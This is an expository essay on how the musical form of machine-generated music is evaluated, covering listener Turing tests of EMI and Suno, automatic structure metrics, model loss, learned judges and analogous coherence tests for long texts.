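People who evaluate generated music usually ask listeners either to rate how good a piece is, in a preference test, or to say whether a person or a machine made it, in a Turing test. The Turing test is named after the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its conversation from a human's. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) report in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* that Turing tests remain one of the most common ways to evaluate generated music. Some of the best-known examples involve a program that composed by rearranging fragments of existing works.

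### How EMI built a piece

The composer David Cope began work on Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, in 1981. Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*, writes that Cope had composer's block while working on an opera and wanted a program that would write in his own style. He found that style too hard to define, so he turned to Bach, Mozart, Chopin and others.

In *Recombinant Music*, Cope (1991) compares his method to the dice games that Haydn and Mozart wrote. In one of Mozart's, a player throws two dice for each of 16 bars, and the total selects one of 11 versions of that bar. The game can produce 11^16 pieces, about 46 quadrillion, and they all work because Mozart wrote the bars to be interchangeable. Sonatas are not written this way, and Cope got "musical gibberish" when he shuffled two sonata excerpts beat by beat.

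EMI first searches for signatures, short patterns that recur in several works by the same composer. It compares the intervals between notes instead of the notes themselves. For example, two bars of a Mozart sonata move by −1, +1, +4, −3, +1 and by −1, +1, +3, −2, +1 semitones. The corresponding intervals differ by at most one semitone, so a program that allows this difference treats the bars as versions of the same pattern. Signatures usually occur near cadences, and EMI keeps each one intact and in its original place in the phrase.

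The program then labels the fragments by function, such as home chord or dominant, and adds finer labels for details such as whether the chord closes a cadence. It takes the sequence of functions from one existing piece as a template. It fills each slot with a fragment that has the right function, often from a different piece, and shifts the fragments up or down so that the melody moves smoothly from one to the next.

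The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Sounds Like Bach*, reduces this to two rules. Each voice must flow from moment to moment as it does in the source pieces, and each fragment must sit in about the same place in the new piece as it did in its source. He compares each fragment to a jigsaw piece, which must fit its neighbours and show the right part of the picture.

EMI's pieces could be well organized as well as smoothly joined, but the program did not generate their overall plans. The template came from a finished work, and for one Mozart-style theme Cope himself decided where phrases would repeat and where they would contrast.

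### The audiences that EMI fooled

Hofstadter, a professor at Indiana University, organized a public test in which the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach himself, one by the musician Steve Larson and one by EMI. According to Garcia, the audience thought EMI's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer.

Having one pianist play every piece was a sensible precaution. Smoliar (1994), in *Computers Compose Music, But Do We Listen?*, argued that audiences listen to performances rather than compositions, and that good playing often matters more than where a piece came from. Cope had used a computer-controlled piano for EMI's first album, and reviewers complained that it sounded stiff. The vote is still weak evidence of how EMI, Larson or Bach would do in general, because it included only one piece from each.

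Hofstadter ran similar tests at his lectures, where about two thirds of the audience usually identified the real Bach. If they were choosing between two pieces, we would expect this result if a third of them recognized Bach and the rest guessed. In a vote at the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty took an EMI mazurka for Chopin, and the real Chopin for the computer's work. Guessing would have split the vote about evenly, so these experts either heard something that misled them or influenced one another.

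### What Hofstadter made of it

UC Santa Cruz (1996) reported that Hofstadter had speculated in the early 1980s that a program able to compose deep and original music would need full human intelligence, and even consciousness. In 1995 he played through an EMI mazurka at the piano. It struck him as nostalgic and a little Polish, and he would not have doubted that it was expressive if someone had told him a person wrote it. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, Hofstadter adds that he might not have accepted the mazurka as a lost work by Chopin, but could easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it.

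EMI was a program with no experience of life or feeling, yet its music seemed to express something. Hofstadter saw three depressing explanations: Chopin, music or the human mind might be much shallower than he had thought.

There are other explanations. Some of the depth may have come from Chopin, who composed the music that EMI took apart. According to Garcia, Hofstadter found only a little comfort in EMI's dependence on earlier composers. The test may also be shallower than it looks. The Bach-style pieces Hofstadter played to audiences were small, and he wondered whether people respond to a few gestures that they associate with a composer. Cope also screened the output, and in *Facing the Music* (1999) he mentions that he usually rejected music that stayed too close to its sources.

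EMI refutes the claim that only a mind that understands music can produce a piece that experts accept as Chopin. These tests didn't address whether a program without such understanding could organize a long work with no template.

### Pairs of songs by people and by Suno

Suno is a service that turns a written request into a finished recording, often with vocals. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used Suno songs that users had shared on an online forum between July 2023 and February 2025, rather than songs generated for the study. The human songs came from a 2019 collection of music by independent artists, which predates Suno.

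Each listener judged four pairs, each with one human song and one AI song. Two of the pairs were random, and the other two came from a set of ten that a program had rated as unusually similar in sound. A fifth pair set the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony against an AI song that opens with an announcement that it is not human. Of the 653 people who logged in, the researchers kept the 308 who recognized the Beethoven and had not heard any of the other songs before, which left 1,232 answers.

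Among the 57% of answers that named one song as AI, listeners were right 53% of the time in random pairs, which is not reliably different from guessing, and 66% of the time in similar pairs. The remaining answers were that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that the listener couldn't say, and none of these counted as correct. Over all the answers, 34% were right.

Similar songs are easier to tell apart, probably because they differ in fewer ways, which makes an artificial voice easier to notice. A metal song and a pop song differ in so many ways that a listener may not be able to tell which differences matter. For songs with lyrics, the score for similar pairs rose to 75%.

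The size of this effect is uncertain, because all the similar pairs came from the same set of ten, and a few of those may have contained an especially obvious fake. In the main statistical model, which allows for differences between pairs and between listeners, the advantage of similar pairs is only marginally significant (p = 0.10). The 53% is also uncertain, because it rests on roughly 350 answers, and the true figure could be as high as 58%.

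Figueiredo and colleagues also invited comments and sorted them into seven topics: vocals, sound, technical aspects, human aspects, lyrics, genre, and general descriptions such as "generic" or "repetitive". Vocals and lyrics came up most often, and musical form was not among the topics. A few people complained of repetition or nonsensical lyrics, but the cues that distinguished right answers from wrong ones concerned sound, production and voice. Form may still have played a part, since people can use structure without being able to name it, as untrained listeners did with Tchaikovsky.

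The songs lasted between one and a half and four minutes, so hearing both songs in a pair took at least three minutes. Listeners spent an average of 2.98 minutes on a pair, excluding ten extreme cases. Many must have stopped before hearing both songs to the end, so they could not have compared the songs as wholes.

### Ratings of humanness and the figure of 97%

Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, used instrumental clips of 45 to 60 seconds, which removed the most obvious clue. One group of listeners rated 18 clips each on a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 6 (definitely human). The researchers had told them to expect both AI and human music, but AI had made every clip. Clips from Suno averaged 3.64, just on the human side of the 3.5 midpoint, and clips from another system, Stable Audio, averaged 2.88.

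The 3.64 average is hard to interpret without any human music for comparison, because recordings by real bands might have averaged 3.7 or 5. Listeners tended to like the clips they rated as more human, with a correlation of 0.78 across the 76 clips. Either judgment could have influenced the other, or both could depend on something else, such as sound quality. The researchers also trimmed the Suno clips to length, so listeners could not hear how the complete pieces were organized.

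In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people can't tell fully AI-generated music from human music. The figure comes from a much larger survey, which the polling company Ipsos ran online in October with 9,000 adults in eight countries. Participants heard three tracks and said which ones they thought were fully AI-generated (Ross, 2025, *97% of people “can’t tell the difference” between AI and human-made music*). Anyone who got even one track wrong counted as failing (O’Brien, *Study*). Someone who flipped a coin for each track would fail 87.5% of the time.

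The actual failure rate was higher than that, so people were not just guessing between two answers. Either many said they didn't know, or something misled them, as at Eastman. All three clips were rock music, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). AI generated two, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. With 9,000 participants, the survey measured reactions to these clips very precisely, but two AI-generated clips are a tiny sample of AI music.

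### What gives the machine away

A listener in a Turing test can use anything that distinguishes the two sources. Suppose a listener notices some telltale sign in a share k of the pairs and guesses in the rest. The expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/2.

If a robotic voice reveals which song is machine-made in 32% of pairs, listeners score 66%. If the developers improve the voice until it reveals this in only 6% of pairs, the score falls to 53%. The machine now appears to pass, although the form of its songs has not changed.

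Programs that detect AI music can rely on signs that have even less to do with form. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) describes earlier work that found characteristic artifacts in the audio signal of songs from Suno and a similar service, Udio. One family of detectors identified songs from these services almost perfectly. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on more than 361,000 tracks, including compressed and deliberately altered versions because detectors that work on clean files may fail on them. A detector that relies on signal artifacts can distinguish AI songs from human ones without assessing how well they are organized.

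When machine-made music passes a blind listening test, its form was at least not bad enough for listeners to tell that a machine made it. But listeners are only weakly sensitive to the order of a piece, so they might not have noticed bad form.

Small tests are also easier for a machine to pass. With 20 answers, listeners need at least 15 right to beat guessing at the usual 5% threshold. If they can really pick out the machine 66% of the time, they will still score below 15 in 72% of such tests, which will then show no significant difference. Lerch and colleagues criticize researchers for treating such a result as success, since small samples and noisy data make it more likely.

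They add that passing may not be much of an achievement. If a model learned from music students' work, listeners might be unable to tell its pieces from the students', but both could be amateurish. Untrained listeners may also not know what distinguishes a Bach chorale from other classical music, in which case they can't judge whether an imitation succeeds.

### If the music satisfies people

Cope thought it was a distraction to ask where music comes from. In *Facing the Music*, he writes that "good music requires no further justification, regardless of its creator," and complains that critics listen for mistakes or for traces of the method. On this view, music that satisfies its listeners has all the coherence it needs. Concatenationists have reason to agree, because they think the value of a piece lies in its parts and in how each leads to the next.

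The argument is persuasive about what most people want from music. Someone who enjoys a song has no reason to stop listening to it because a theorist can't find a plan in it. But listeners in several experiments liked scrambled pieces almost as much as the originals, so the same reasoning implies that the scrambled pieces are coherent enough too. A committed concatenationist can accept this, but an architectonicist would ask how well those listeners knew the music.

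Satisfaction also varies between listeners. The critic Jim Aikin, whom Cope quotes, heard characteristic turns of phrase and correctly placed cadences in EMI's imitation of Mozart but still called it "bad Mozart". Aikin was not a neutral judge, because he knew that a computer had composed the piece and claimed that no program could ever write good Mozart. A blind test would have shown whether he could hear the fault without knowing the source.

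Even if Cope is right about the value of music, listeners' satisfaction doesn't show whether a model's competence is shallow. A model might please everyone with three-minute songs and still fail to follow a plan through a longer piece, or fail at a task where the parts have to be consistent with each other.

### Adding a scrambled human piece

A better test would remove the clues unrelated to form and check that the judges can hear form.

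Listeners should hear both the human piece and the generated one in full before they answer. The two should match in style, length and sound. The surest way to match the sound is to have the same musicians play everything, as in a 2016 study of string quartets by people and computers that Stammer and colleagues mention. With Suno's songs, someone would first have to write out the notes. The evaluator should also use many pieces and choose them at random, because a developer's favourites may be much better than typical output. In *Between the AI and Me*, Sarmento, Loth and Barthet (2024) compared random and hand-picked examples of AI-generated progressive metal by having 32 fans of the genre judge both.

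Researchers should also ask listeners which piece is better organized, rather than which one a human wrote, to direct their attention to the form. Asking about authorship invites them to hunt for clues.

To find out whether listeners can answer that question, the evaluator can borrow MUSHRA, a procedure for testing audio quality. Listeners rate several versions of the same recording, including the unlabeled original and an "anchor" of known quality. Lerch and colleagues explain that the anchor gives listeners a fixed point of comparison. In a test of form, an intact human piece could serve as the original and a scrambled copy as the anchor. Musicians would play the scrambled copy from a score rewritten to make the joins smooth.

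To qualify, a judge might have to prefer the intact version to the scrambled one in at least 10 of 12 pairs. About 2 in 100 people who guessed (1.9%) would still pass, so the evaluator should mix new scrambled pairs into the main test to check the judges again.

The table gives three possible results, with made-up numbers.

| Panel prefers intact to scrambled human piece | Panel prefers human to generated piece | Interpretation |
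|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | The panel can't hear this kind of form, so the test is uninformative |
| 90% | 52% | The generated pieces sound about as well organized as the human ones |
| 90% | 85% | The generated pieces sound less well organized |

Without the scrambled piece, the first two results would look identical, and the developers could report both as a success.

Suitable judges probably exist. Stammer and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Irish folk musicians identified AI tunes mainly by excessive repetition, rigid or unnatural structure and odd progressions. These musicians knew the style as players, and they named the kind of fault that rarely came up in the comments on Suno's songs.

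A scrambled piece has a fairly crude fault, and a panel that rejects it might still accept a movement that ends in the wrong key. An evaluator who cares about keys needs a control that ends in the wrong key, such as the copied version of Mozart's K. 310.

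## Automatic measures of form in generated music

Testing every new version of a model on a qualified panel of listeners would be slow and expensive, so developers also use programs to score generated music. A program can compare every moment of a piece with every other, however far apart, without a listener's fatigue or lapses of memory. But it measures only what its designer chose, and the most widely used score was not designed to measure form.

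### Finding repeats in a table

A self-similarity matrix is a table that compares every moment of a piece with every other. Suppose a piece has six phrases of six seconds each, in the order p q r p q s, where a repeated letter means a repeated phrase. The table has a 1 where two phrases match and a 0 where they differ.

| | 1: p | 2: q | 3: r | 4: p | 5: q | 6: s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: p | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
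| 2: q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3: r | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: p | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5: q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6: s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The main diagonal contains only 1s because every phrase matches itself. The repeat appears as a shorter diagonal stripe, where phrase 1 matches phrase 4 and phrase 2 matches phrase 5. The stripe is two phrases long, so the repeated material lasts 12 seconds. It lies three phrases away from the main diagonal, so the material returns after 18 seconds. Real programs compare much shorter moments and record degrees of similarity instead of yes or no.

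A fitness scape plot uses the matrix to chart repetition at every length. Each point on the chart stands for one segment of the piece, and its value, the fitness, measures from 0 to 1 how strongly the piece repeats that segment. Wu and Yang (2020), in *The Jazz Transformer on the Front Line*, reduced this chart to a few numbers that they call structureness indicators:

SI(l, u) = max s(i, j), for l ≤ i ≤ u and 1 ≤ j ≤ N.

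Here s(i, j) is the fitness of the segment i seconds long and centred at second j, and N is the length of the piece in seconds. The indicator is the highest fitness among all segments between l and u seconds long, so it measures the strongest repeat within that range of durations. Wu and Yang used 3 to 8 seconds for short-term, 8 to 15 seconds for medium-term and 15 seconds or more for long-term structure.

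A simplified version of fitness compares each segment with every other segment of the same length that does not overlap it, and takes the largest share of phrases that match in order. In p q r p q s, the 18-second segment p q r matches p q s in two phrases out of three, which gives 0.67.

| Order of phrases | 6-second segments | 12-second segments | 18-second segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| p q r p q s | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
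| p p q q r s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| p q r s t u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p p p p p p | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pieces p q r p q s and p p q q r s contain the same phrases in a different order, and the indicators distinguish them at 12 and 18 seconds. The indicators can also identify p q r s t u, in which no phrase repeats. However, a piece that plays one phrase six times scores highest.

The indicators also don't measure whether a passage returns in the right way. A program that compares exact pitches would probably score the faulty copy of Mozart's K. 310 above the real movement, because in the copy the second theme returns in its original key. A program that disregards key would score the two returns the same, so neither program would identify the version that ends in the home key.

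### The Jazz Transformer

Wu and Yang developed the indicators to find out what was wrong with their model. They had trained a transformer with about 41 million parameters on 409 jazz solos from a database in which annotators had checked the notes and chords and marked the phrases and sections. They trained one version on both the music and these structural labels, and another on the music alone.

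In a blind test, 59 people each heard four one-minute pieces, two real and two by the version with labels. They rated the model's pieces lower for overall quality, memorability, structure and richness. Wu and Yang then calculated the indicators for 50 pieces of 32 bars from each version and for the 409 human solos.

| Source | 3–8 seconds | 8–15 seconds | 15 seconds or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without labels | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
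| Model with labels | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Human solos | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The human solos repeat material about as strongly at long durations as at short ones, while the model's repetition weakens as the duration increases. The labels marking where each section began and ended seem to have helped only with short repeats.

Part of the gap may come from the lengths of the pieces. The human solos last about 100 seconds on average, and 32 bars of four beats are shorter than that at any tempo above 77 beats per minute. A longer piece contains more segments, any of which could raise its maximum. But Wu and Yang also compared two pieces of the same length, and found repeats of 20 to 30 seconds in the human one and almost none longer than 10 seconds in the model's.

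Listeners had rated the structure of those two pieces 3.54 and 3.14 out of 5. The small difference is unsurprising, because the model's piece was its highest rated for structure. But the ratings alone would not have shown that one piece had almost no long repeats.

The experiment is still useful because the same model did very well on a multiple-choice quiz, although a small model from 2020 is weak evidence of what current systems can do. For each question, Wu and Yang gave the model the first eight bars of a solo and four possible continuations, each also eight bars long. They counted the continuation whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model as its answer. The version with labels chose the true continuation in 83 of 100 questions and the version without labels in 80, while guessing would have scored about 25.

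Wu and Yang suggested that high accuracy would show "a good overall understanding of Jazz music". But they drew the three wrong answers from other pieces, which usually differ from the opening in obvious ways. Their encoding includes the tempo at every beat, so the tempo appears 32 times in each eight-bar continuation. If the opening is slow and three of the options are fast, a model can find the answer without using melody, harmony or form. The chords and the range of notes offer similar clues.

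Taking the wrong answers from elsewhere in the same solo would remove many of these clues, because all four options would have a similar tempo, style and set of chords. Even this harder quiz would test only 16 bars, and a model could still answer some questions from how smoothly each option joins the opening.

### Comparing collections of sounds

Most developers of audio models report the Fréchet Audio Distance, which measures how closely a collection of generated recordings resembles a collection of real ones. A neural network first converts each stretch of audio into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes how it sounds. The program then pools the embeddings from each collection and summarizes them by their averages and their spread, as if they followed a bell curve. If each embedding had only one number, the distance between the real collection r and the generated collection g would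 be

FAD = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²,

where μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. Real embeddings have many numbers, so the full formula uses lists of averages and tables of covariances:

FAD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

A lower distance means that the collections sound more alike.

Pooling discards the order of the stretches. Suppose the network gives phrases p, q, r and s the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. The piece p q r p q s then has the values 2, 4, 6, 2, 4 and 8, with an average of 4.33 and a standard deviation of 2.13. Reordering the phrases as p p q q r s changes neither figure, so the distance between the two pieces is zero. A model that produced all the right sounds in a meaningless order could therefore get a nearly perfect score.

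In practice, the measure is partly sensitive to order. If the network analyses ten seconds at a time, the order of events within those ten seconds can affect the embedding, and rearranging a piece also creates new stretches that cross the cuts. But order over longer spans has no effect.

The distance became popular for reasons unrelated to form. Modrzejewski and colleagues explain that it takes little computation, doesn't need a matching real recording for each generated one, and originally matched people's ratings of distorted music better than older measures did. Later research found that scores depend on the choice of network and reference collection, which makes them hard to compare across papers. The scores also correlate only weakly with people's preferences between modern systems. A newer alternative, MAUVE Audio Divergence, agrees better with those preferences, but the scrambling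 experiments showed that preference is a weak guide to form.

*MusicWeaver* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2025) compares how automatic measures and human raters rank generated clips. Twenty people with experience in music production or music research rated the clips. The Fréchet distance, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, had a correlation of 0.56 with their ratings of quality and 0.39 with their ratings of structure. Scores for how well the music matched its prompt had a correlation of 0.44 with ratings of structure.

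Matching a prompt has little to do with form, so these correlations probably arise because clips that do well in one respect tend to do well in others. A system that makes better sounds may also organize them better, or listeners may rate structure higher in music they enjoy. The correlation between a proposed measure of form and listeners' ratings of structure therefore needs to exceed about 0.4 to count as evidence that the measure detects form.

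### How a model's loss responds to damage

Another approach is to give a piece to a music model and calculate its loss. For a sequence of tokens x_1 to x_T,

loss = −Σ log p(x_t | all earlier tokens),

so a token that the model finds unlikely adds a lot to the total. A disorganized piece ought to have a high loss if the model has learned how music is organized.

Li, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Noise Lowers the Loss*, tested this idea by damaging music. They ran four versions of MusicGen, an audio model that divides each second into 50 steps, on 20 songs from the model's training data, 140 pieces that MusicGen had generated and 78 classical pieces. They replaced between a tenth of a second and four seconds of each 15-second clip with white noise of the same loudness, starting five seconds in.

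A very short burst of noise hardly changed the total loss. Longer bursts reduced it, and the reduction grew with their length. A clip with four seconds of noise in the middle therefore scored better than the intact music. A second model, YuE, gave a similar result. When the researchers damaged music that YuE had generated, every damaged clip had a lower loss than the original.

The step-by-step loss explains this result. When the noise begins, the loss jumps for about a tenth of a second, or five steps. It then drops and stays low, because steady noise is easier to predict than music. When the music resumes, the loss fluctuates around its previous level.

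An example with invented numbers shows why the total loss is misleading. Suppose the loss averages 4 per step, for a total of 3,000 over 750 steps, and four seconds of noise then replace 200 of those steps. If the first five noise steps have a loss of 8, they add 20 to the total. If the other 195 have a loss of 3, they subtract 195. The new total is 2,825, about 6% better than before, even though the loss doubled when the noise began.

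Li and colleagues then shuffled the music instead of replacing it, using segments from 20 milliseconds to four seconds long. This is closer to the scrambling experiments with listeners. Shuffling short segments raised the loss sharply. With longer segments, the loss settled after the initial disruption, and the total loss stayed close to that of the original music.

They call this pattern the Context Amnesia Effect and suggest that the model loses access to the music before the disruption, but the loss curve does not establish that. Once a moved segment has begun, the last second of sound may be enough to predict most of what follows, whether or not the model can still access the earlier music. A low loss would then mean only that distant context makes little difference to most predictions. The average loss over a long text can be low for the same reason.

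The longest segments in the experiment lasted four seconds, so the study did not test the order of whole sections. A change in their order would probably be even harder to detect this way, since there would be fewer joins and a smooth join might cause no jump.

Li and colleagues recommend looking at the shape of the loss curve instead of its total. A sharp peak can locate a bad join, which listeners usually miss. But looking for peaks at the joins would not reveal that sections were in the wrong order if they were joined well.

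Training a model to a lower loss does not necessarily give the music it generates more form either. As Wu and Yang trained their version with labels from a loss of 0.80 to 0.10, the long-term structureness of its music stayed between 0.10 and 0.12.

### High scores for copying

A measure that favours pure repetition does the most harm when developers use it to choose or train a model, because the model can improve its score by copying.

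Liu and Tang guarded against this by requiring units with different letters to differ. Their results for each form show how strongly a model can tend to copy. Before using any rewards, they trained a version of Qwen3-4B on 12,890 requests, each paired with a tune that satisfied it. For requests about form, they took the first two four-bar units of an Irish tune and arranged them in the required order. A program checked every example, so none paired a request for ABAB with four identical units.

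The trained model did so anyway in 26 of 43 tests (60%) and satisfied the request in only 14 (33%). Liu and Tang then trained this model further with rewards from the checking program, and its success rate for ABAB rose to 79%.

| Requested form | Success after supervised training | Four identical units | Success after adding rewards | Four identical units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABA | 74% | 19% | 86% | 7% |
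| AABB | 77% | 14% | 77% | 17% |
| ABAB | 33% | 60% | 79% | 14% |

Success means meeting every requirement in the request, and about half of the requests specified more than the form. ABAB may be harder because only it, of the three forms, requires new material in the second unit. A model that tends to begin by repeating itself will start AABA and AABB correctly but get the second unit of ABAB wrong.

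The improvement comes from a secondary experiment, not from the main model, which never went through the supervised stage. The secondary experiment's model satisfied 81% of all requests about form, up from 60% before the rewards. When Liu and Tang repeated the training from the same starting point with nearly identical settings and a different random seed, the success rate fell to 38%. Checkable rewards can therefore reduce copying, but not reliably from this starting point.

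The model copied more when trained with other versions of the reward. With the usual reward, it wrote four identical units in 15 of 120 tests. Without the bonus for satisfying the whole request, it did so in 74. In both cases, 119 of the 120 tunes contained all the repetition requested, so an evaluator who measured only repetition would have found no difference between the two models.

Liu and Tang tried a reward that gave no credit for form when all four units were identical, but about 76% of tunes across two runs still had identical units. The cause is unclear because that version changed several parts of the reward at once. Copying may have been a safe way to meet other requirements, since a unit with the right notes and rhythms still has them when it is repeated.

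Penalizing all repetition would create the opposite problem. In *BEAT*, Qian, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that when models continued pieces from a four-bar opening, existing methods tended either to introduce too much new material or to get stuck in loops, so they examined repetition and diversity together. This can identify both extremes, but a good balance of the two does not guarantee a good arrangement. For example, the pieces p q r p q s and p p q q r s order their phrases differently but have the same number of repeated phrases and the same number of different ones.

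### Combining several measures

Wang and colleagues went further and combined five measurements into a Structure Coherence Score:

SCS = 100 × (beat + tempo + boundaries + recurrence + cohesion) / 5.

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Beat measures how well the notes line up with a regular pulse, and tempo measures how steady that pulse is. Boundaries measures the contrast where one section ends and the next begins, recurrence measures how closely returning sections resemble each other, and cohesion measures how similar the bars within a section are.

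The score correlated at 0.72 with the 20 raters' judgments of structure, well above the 0.39 for the Fréchet distance. It also fell in longer pieces, where we would expect form to be harder to maintain. The ACE-Step system's score dropped from 80.3 at one minute to 70.2 at three. The score for MusicWeaver, Wang and colleagues' own model, which plans the sections before it produces any sound, dropped only from 84.1 to 80.8.

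These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the score detects form specifically. Beat and tempo make up two fifths of it, and a piece can keep perfect time without having a coherent overall form. Wang and colleagues compared seven systems, which rank in the same order by beat alone as by the full score. The systems that kept better time also did better on the other parts, so the comparison cannot show what each part contributes.

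The recurrence measurement compares the embeddings of sections with the same label. In the labelling method that Wang and colleagues describe, a program gives two sections the same label if their embeddings are similar enough. If the measurement uses those labels, it will find the sections similar partly because the program chose their labels by similarity. The labels are also imperfect. On 600 clips that people had annotated, the program scored 78 out of 100 for locating section boundaries and 70 for linking sections that share material.

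A piece that repeats endlessly could still score high. If the program divided it into sections, the piece could get full marks for everything except boundaries. With a steady beat, it would score 80 out of 100, which is higher than the average scores of five of the seven systems on one-off text prompts.

The experiment most relevant to order is by Wang and colleagues, who shuffled the plan that MusicWeaver follows. The score fell from 83.2 to 62.4, as a measure of form should. But the Fréchet distance also rose from 1.51 to 2.31, which suggests that the music sounded worse. Rearranging sections of finished recordings, with smooth joins between them, would better isolate the effect of order.

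### Programs that learn to judge songs

Developers can also train a program on human ratings to predict the ratings of new songs. Such a program can detect qualities that nobody has managed to define. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe SongBench, a benchmark that uses a program trained on expert annotations to score melody, arrangement, vocals, mixing and structure separately.

SongBench reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between its judge's structure scores and those of experts. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the songs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, so 0.82 is close agreement. When SongBench compares whole systems instead of individual songs, the correlation rises to 0.89, probably because some errors on individual songs cancel out.

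A high correlation does not show which features a learned judge uses, because the judge can use any feature that goes with high ratings in its training data. Judges trained on SongEval, another collection of ratings, learned to treat genre as a sign of quality and overrated pop music. A structure judge might similarly give high scores to polished production if professionally produced songs in its training data also tended to be well organized. Modrzejewski and colleagues also caution that these judges rely on small groups of raters.

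An evaluator could check for such shortcuts by giving the judge the same scrambled copies used to test human listeners, along with songs that repeat a single section. If the judge gives a song and its scrambled copy the same score, its agreement with experts must come from something other than the order of the sections.

The problem gets worse when developers use the judge's scores as rewards in training. Suppose a judge gives extra marks for a drum fill before each chorus, because well-organized songs in its training data often had one. On ordinary songs, scoring this way may do little harm and may even improve the judge's accuracy. But a model trained to raise the judge's scores can learn to add drum fills everywhere. The scores then rise without any improvement in form, and reporting them as evidence of success would be circular.

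Something like this has already happened in systems that accompany a live musician. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe research in which training with rewards pushed a model toward music that was coherent but repetitive. They recommend that developers who train against a judge also collect human ratings of the same pieces and report scores from a judge that was not used in training. A second judge gives more independent evidence if it was trained on different ratings, since two judges trained on the same ratings may share shortcuts.

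Wang and colleagues' score and the SongBench judge agree with human ratings of structure better than the Fréchet distance does, but neither has become a standard. Developers still compare self-similarity matrices of real and generated music by eye. In their October 2026 tutorial, Modrzejewski and colleagues conclude that no accepted measure can distinguish a three-minute piece with a coherent form from one that drifts but sounds plausible at every moment.

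## Tests of coherence in long texts

Language models have shown the same gap between fluency and coherence as music models. *Style over Story* (2025) cites 2022 research in which language models wrote fluent passages but had trouble keeping a long plot coherent. Researchers have studied the problem partly by scrambling text, as psychologists did with music. Text also allows tests that music does not, because a later passage in a story can contradict facts stated earlier.

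### Shuffling sentences

In the shuffle test, a program receives a document and a copy with its sentences in random order, and has to pick out the original. Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, trained a language model on this task for less than ten minutes, and it picked the original 97.8% of the time in a standard set of newspaper articles. They doubted that it had learned to judge coherence, because it might only have learned what shuffled text looks like. They recommended using a model that has never trained on shuffled text, and choosing whichever version that model rates as more likely.

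Even then, checking neighbouring sentences may be enough to detect the shuffling. In one of their examples, Jesse and Hayden go to the park, Hayden brings coffee and Jesse, on the other hand, prefers tea. The shuffled version opens with the sentence about tea, so "on the other hand" has nothing to contrast with. A 20-sentence document has 19 joins, and a random order preserves only about one of them, so there are many such clues.

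Laban and colleagues therefore moved sentences in blocks. In a 20-sentence document, moving blocks of five can disrupt only the three joins between blocks, and the other 16 pairs of neighbouring sentences stay together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from people and from GPT-2, a language model released in 2019.

| Sentences per block | Joins between blocks | People, newspaper | GPT-2, newspaper | GPT-2, legal texts | GPT-2, Reddit stories |
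|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 98.7 | 89.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 94.0 | 85.3 | 94.5 | 53.8 |

On the Reddit stories, GPT-2's score fell almost to chance (50%). People took only the newspaper test, so we don't know how hard the Reddit stories are for them. The scores are too old to indicate what current models can do, but they show that a detector can score very well on shuffled sentences and still fail when fewer of the joins between sentences are wrong.

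People's steady performance is weaker evidence than it seems that they grasped the text as a whole. The readers, some of whom were the researchers, knew that one version had been reordered. Lalitte and Bigand smoothed the joins in their music, but nobody did so for these texts, so a single misplaced pronoun could show which version was out of order.

### Damaging the distant context

Another approach is to damage text well before the word a model is predicting and measure how much the loss rises. Early results suggested that models made only crude use of such text. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) reports that a recurrent network used about 200 tokens of context and was sensitive to word order mainly in the nearest part.

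O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained transformers on Wikipedia articles. They put 512 tokens of damaged text before a stretch of intact text, and measured the loss on tokens at least 256 places after the damage. They then calculated

share of information lost = (loss with damaged text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the distant text − loss with intact text).

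If the loss is 3.04 without the distant text, 3.00 with it intact and 3.02 with it damaged, the damage has destroyed half of the useful information in that text. O'Connor and Andreas trained a separate model for each kind of damage, so that a higher loss would reflect missing information and not just unfamiliar input.

| Damage to the distant text | Information lost |
|---|---|
| Sentences in random order | 14% |
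| Words in random order within each sentence | 55% |
| Earlier text from the same article in its place | 69% |
| All words in random order | 84% |

Sentence order thus contributed little, although reordering an article's sentences can ruin its argument. The distant text also helped little even when intact. O'Connor and Andreas measure this benefit by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens reduced perplexity by only about 4%, so losing 14% of that benefit would raise perplexity by roughly half a percent.

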